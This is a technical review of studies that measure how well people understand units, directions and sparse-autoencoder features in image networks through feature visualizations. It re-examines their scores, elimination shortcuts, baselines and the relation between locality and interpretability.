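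In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), online workers described features after seeing strongly activating photographs, heatmaps of the important regions and synthetic images. They rated the synthetic images most useful in about 18% of answers, and chose both the synthetic images and the heatmaps in another 32%. The study doesn't provide a comparable recognition rate, and because the workers also saw photographs, their descriptions can't show what the synthetic images conveyed alone.

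### Combining four measures into InterpScore

Bocini's InterpScore averages four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Selectivity ($S$)** estimates how often a photograph of the concept activates the unit more than a photograph of something else.
- **Causal impact ($C$)** reflects how much the network's final output changes when the unit's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- **Robustness ($R$)** compares the unit's activation for altered and clean photographs, using only altered photographs that people still recognized.
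- **Human consistency ($H$)** is the share of selected images in which people recognized the concept.

For the sailboat unit, this gives

$$\frac{S+C+R+H}{4} = \frac{1.000+0.136+0.161+0.834}{4} \approx 0.533.$$

The four measures have equal weights but unequal influence. Selectivity is almost exactly 1 for all ten units, so it adds about 0.25 to every score and hardly affects the ranking. Human consistency varies most, and its correlation with the full InterpScore is 0.86, based on the published scores.

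Human consistency pools a unit's DeepDream images with all clean and altered photographs of the concept that activate the unit above a threshold, so a high value is not evidence that people can read the unit's synthetic images. The Trump unit scores 0.61 although nobody recognized its DeepDream images. If people recognized 65% of the photographs in its pool, DeepDream images made up only about 6% of that pool. The mix can also differ between units, because a unit that responds weakly to altered photographs will have fewer of them above the threshold.

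### Whether the other three measures predict recognition

Bocini also averages the three measures without $H$ and reports that this average predicts human recognition better than selectivity does. The table gives the average for each unit.

| Unit | Average of $S$, $C$ and $R$ | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic alphabet | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Fire | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Trump | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Droplets | 0.49 | 0.63 |
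| Australia | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Raised hand | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Fashion model | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Sailboat | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Mushrooms | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Puppies | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The reported rank correlation is 0.33, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.347). The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

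The published scores don't reproduce even that figure. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.09 across the ten units, and 0.35 without the Arabic alphabet unit. This result depends too heavily on one unit to support a general claim.

Bocini's second piece of evidence is a gain of about 0.20 in explained variance over selectivity. Selectivity is a very weak baseline because it hardly varies and so can't explain much. Nine of the ten units score 1.000 and the tenth scores 0.999. With only ten units, even random numbers would explain 11% of the variance on average, and at least 20% about one time in five.

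This gain doesn't match the published scores either. The three-measure average explains only about 0.4% of the variance in human consistency, too little for a gain of 20 percentage points. The correlations with human consistency in the thesis's appendix also don't support the gain: −0.20 for causal impact, 0.03 for robustness and −0.01 for selectivity. The figures in the main text may come from another version of the scores.

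The three-measure average is also not fully independent of people, because robustness counts only images that people recognized. Bocini's data therefore don't establish that the average predicts recognition. The machine interpretability score of Zimmermann and colleagues has far better support as a predictor, but it predicts people's forced choices with photographs rather than how they name images.

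## Answering by elimination, and tests that prevent it

In the usual forced choice, people can answer correctly without learning what the unit responds to, by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. Several participants in the first experiment said they ruled out photographs this way. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how well people can do with this shortcut and proposed two tests that don't allow it.

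### Ruling out the wrong photograph

In one trial in the style of the nine-network study, the weak references make it obvious that the unit doesn't respond to corn, but it is hard to say what the strong references have in common. A participant only has to notice which of the two query images belongs with the corn and choose the other.

To find out how often this works, the group replaced the nine strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs carry little or no information about what activates the unit. Someone who relied only on the strong references would now be right half the time.

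| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all answers as independent. Each person gave 40 answers, and different people judged the same units. If the true baseline varied by 10 points between units, and there were 80 units per network, the margins would be about 3 points. ResNet-50 would still be clearly above 50%, but ViT-B/32 would be only slightly above it.

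Mid-ranked photographs are also an imperfect substitute for showing nothing. They may happen to resemble the wrong query image and mislead people, in which case the control understates how well people can do with the weak references alone. Or they may slightly resemble the right one, since they activate the unit more than the weak references do. A condition with only the weak references would measure elimination more directly.

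### Subtracting the baseline

In the nine-network study, people shown photographs scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The paper gives the ViT-B/32 gain as 27 points, apparently because the May 2026 version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* put the baseline at 53%.

The group concludes that raw accuracies can't be compared between networks. That seems right, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. The two gains differ by 3.4 points, and if each raw accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, that difference has a margin of about 4. The raw accuracies and the baselines also come from different experiments with different participants.

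The reversal depends on the choice to subtract, too. The formula from the experiment with covered squares instead gives the share $k$ of trials in which the strong references settle the answer:

$$k_{\text{ResNet}} = \frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60} \approx 0.58, \qquad k_{\text{ViT}} = \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536} \approx 0.57.$$

By this measure the two networks are tied, so the control removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand. It doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier.

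### What elimination could explain

Only two of the nine networks have a measured baseline, so differences of a few points between the others are hard to interpret. For those two, accuracy in the ordinary test was more than 20 points above the control's baseline, so people may still learn something from strong references. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, people still scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image.

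The control used photographs as references, and nobody has measured the baseline for synthetic images. The synthetic baseline could be lower, because people can only rule out an answer if they can recognize what the weakly activating images show. If the baseline in the first experiment were 60% for photographs and 50% for synthetic images, the accuracies of 92% and 82% would both be 32 points above baseline, and elimination would explain the whole advantage of photographs. But elimination can't explain the 9-point advantage in the layout with a single strong image, where there was nothing to eliminate.

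Part of the drop in accuracy on milder query images may also occur because elimination becomes harder. The weakly activating photograph in those trials is milder too, so it probably resembles the weak references less.

The machine interpretability score can also be raised by elimination, and Zimmermann and colleagues set its scale using human answers that were partly reached that way. The score can still predict forced-choice accuracy well, but some of the differences between the 835 ranked networks could be differences in baseline. Running the program with mid-ranked photographs in place of the strong references would estimate each unit's baseline with little effort.

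A person who answers by elimination, knowing that corn gives a unit a very low activation, can predict some of the unit's behaviour. That is a kind of understanding if the claim is about prediction at the two extremes. But the person doesn't know what makes the unit respond, which is what feature visualizations are supposed to show.

### Matching the weak images in meaning

Elimination is also harder in a forced choice when the weak images show the same kinds of things as the strong ones. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single neurons with combinations of neurons. Its first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), reports three experiments on ResNet-50, one of which introduced this matching of weak and strong images.

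The combinations come from non-negative matrix factorization, which is not a sparse autoencoder but has a similar purpose. For each of 80 neurons, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and collected the whole layer's activations in a matrix $A$. They then approximated it as

$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

The ten rows of $W$, called directions, are patterns of activation across the layer, and $U$ records how much of each pattern every photograph contains. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, one direction might capture the cats and another the cars. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest, ranked photographs by it, and ran the usual test.

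The matched experiment used weak images with the same mix of ImageNet labels as the strong ones. If the strong images showed several dog breeds, the weak ones should too. The weak images came from a search of the 400 least activating photographs for ten that matched, enough for nine references and a query image. When no match was found, the search was repeated with broader categories. The query images still came from near the two ends of the activation ranking, so this is a different kind of difficulty from using photographs with less extreme activations.

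| Experiment | Single neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual forced choice | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| Weak images matched in meaning | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| Matched, with four of each nine references synthetic | 74.1 ± 1.7% | 80.0 ± 1.6% |

Matching lowered accuracy by less than 3 points for neurons and did not lower it for directions. Neither the overall effect nor its difference between neurons and directions was significant. But in the last block of the network, the advantage of directions over neurons grew from 8.2 to 17.1 points with matching. Neurons there tend to respond to particular classes, so subject matter should reveal the answer more often. The researchers consider the matching only partly successful because many trials were matched only by broad category, so the small effect is weak evidence that elimination doesn't matter.

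The last row directly concerns feature visualization. Replacing four of the nine photographs in each group with MACO images significantly lowered accuracy. The synthetic images may have confused people, or people may have done worse only because they had four fewer photographs.

The advantage of directions over neurons was significant in all three experiments (p = 0.04, p < 0.001 and p = 0.01). The researchers also tested a second rule for choosing directions, which picked the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300. The advantage was not significant with that rule (p = 0.16), and they settled on the first rule after analysing both. The later experiments confirm the result for the first rule with new participants, but they tested only the most common of ten directions for each neuron. They therefore show that the main pattern among a neuron's top photographs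 is easier to recognize than the neuron itself. The other nine directions might be harder to recognize.

The published version adds a second convolutional network, VGG16. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG16 when people judged directions, but comparing single neurons did not reveal this difference.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also replaces single units, this time with features from a sparse autoencoder. If $v$ is the list of activations at one position in the image, the autoencoder computes

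$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The list $z$ holds the features and is much longer than $v$, but TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat v$ is as close to $v$ as possible.

A layer with two neurons shows why this might help. Suppose feathers activate only the first neuron, grass only the second, and corn both equally. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both feathers and corn. An autoencoder could learn three directions, $(1,0)$ for feathers, $(0,1)$ for grass and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for corn. Activations of $(3,3)$ could then mean either feathers and grass together or corn alone with a value of 4.2. If $K=1$, only corn gives the right reconstruction.

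This training doesn't require the features to make sense to people. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron and autoencoder feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. The best neurons in the CLIP layers they examined scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored above 0.5 and sometimes reached 1. To check the score, they showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 questions. This supports using the score to measure how alike the images look, but participants didn't have to predict a feature's response to a new image.

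In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on such features inconclusive. They compared common quality measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, and most did not agree with one another. Their own score uses a language model in place of a person. Its correlation with human performance was 0.62 in a survey of 16 people, but the survey covered only two features, and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

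*Capability ≠ Interpretability* trained one autoencoder on the final representation of each of six vision transformers. Each autoencoder has ten times as many features as the layer has activations (3,840 features for the smallest network and 7,680 for the others), with 38 active at a time. The paper then retrained every autoencoder from a different random start. The share of features with a close counterpart in the second run ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2, so many features depend on the training run as well as on the network. Excluding the features without a close counterpart changed no network's score on the clicking test by more than 3.3 points.

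### Clicking where a feature responds

In the clicking test, a participant sees a MACO image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph that shows where the feature responds. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and estimates which parts matter. The participant then clicks where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph. The test has no weak references and no second photograph to rule out.

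Every group saw all three kinds of explanation together, so a good score can't be credited to the synthetic image. The photographs and heatmaps may have been enough.

A program scores the click using the new photograph's own heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's mean. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

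Suppose a feature responds to a bird's beak, and 70% of the pixels are no hotter than the mean. A click close to the beak lands on a pixel hotter than 94% of the image, so its score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.30 = 0.90$. A click on a branch, where the heat is at the 35th percentile, scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly the mean heat scores 0.5, which the group defines as chance.

This is not what random clicking would earn. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so it scores 0.25 on average when it falls below the mean and 0.75 when it falls above. The expected score is

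$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1-p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu,$$

or 0.40 for the beak. It equals 0.5 only when the mean is also the median. The May version of the paper stated that random clicks average 0.5 for every feature, and the revised version leaves this sentence out. The level reached by guessing still differs between features, which is the problem the formula was meant to solve.

The experiment had no group without explanations, which is a larger gap. The researchers chose one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and took the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of it, giving 1,677 trials per network. These features will often lie on the main object. If the same photographs served as the query images, as the number of trials suggests, a person could score well by always clicking on the main object. In the experiment with covered squares, people without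 references were right 60% of the time, probably for a similar reason. The researchers could estimate this baseline from their existing clicks by scoring each one against the heatmaps of other features in the same photograph.

### Describing a feature in words

In the describing test, other participants saw the same kind of explanation, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This test uses two computed measures instead of the list of correct answers that a naming test needs.

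Plausibility measures how well the description fits the images. A program crops each of the nine photographs around the point of strongest activation, uses CLIP to convert the crops and the description into lists of numbers, and averages the cosine similarities between the description and each crop. Scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature average 0.19. Cropping makes the score favor more precise descriptions. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" 0.26 on the crops, but both scored 0.31 on the whole photographs.

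Agreement measures whether different people describe a feature in similar terms. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and agreement is the average similarity between every pair of descriptions of the same feature. "Beak" and "bird's bill" therefore count as agreeing, although they share no word. People can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if they all write "bird" for a feature that responds to feathers.

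CLIP is one of the six networks tested, but the researchers repeated the plausibility scoring with six other image-and-text models. Among the five networks of the same size, the one trained with labels always ranked first and SigLIP ranked last.

### Six vision transformers

The researchers recruited about 440 people through Prolific and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. Colin and colleagues report that 228 people took the clicking test, about 40 per network. That leaves 149 people for the 4,470 descriptions.

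ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. ViT-S is smaller than the other five. The click scores are medians in percent. The rescored column uses the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC.

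| Network | Click score | Rescored | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B outperformed all four foundation models on the clicking test and on both measures of the descriptions. The group concludes that foundation models are harder to understand than a network of the same size trained with labels. The gap depends heavily on the heatmaps. With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. Clicking on the main object might also work better for ViT-B, because training on ImageNet classes rewards features on the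 labelled object.

People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and agreement. The paper reports correlations of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. Across the six averages in the table, the correlations are only 0.22 and 0.06, so the published ones were probably calculated across individual features. If so, confidence weakly predicts which features people describe well, and is even worse at predicting which network they understand. In the nine-network study, too, confidence was a poor predictor of whether an answer based on synthetic images was correct.

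### Features that respond in one place

The group looked for properties of the networks that go with high scores. Locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's response is within the image, had the closest relation. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the measure is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 1 if all the heat is in one pixel, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do.

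Across the six networks, average locality correlated with the click score at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. People have something definite to look for when a feature responds to one spot, but have to guess what a large region has in common when the feature is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking test.

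Part of the relation may come from the measurements. A focused heatmap is a clearer explanation because it marks the relevant spot in all nine photographs. The crops used for plausibility also capture a small feature better than a diffuse one. Agreement, which doesn't depend on crops or on the query image's heatmap, has the weakest correlation of the three (p = 0.048).

Networks also scored higher on the clicking test if their judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, were closer to people's (0.84, p = 0.036). Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as those between two butterfly species, showed no such relation.

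Classification accuracy did not correlate significantly with the click score (−0.48, p = 0.33), and the group concludes that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six networks are too few to establish that, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The study could easily have missed a fairly strong tendency for more accurate networks to be harder to understand.
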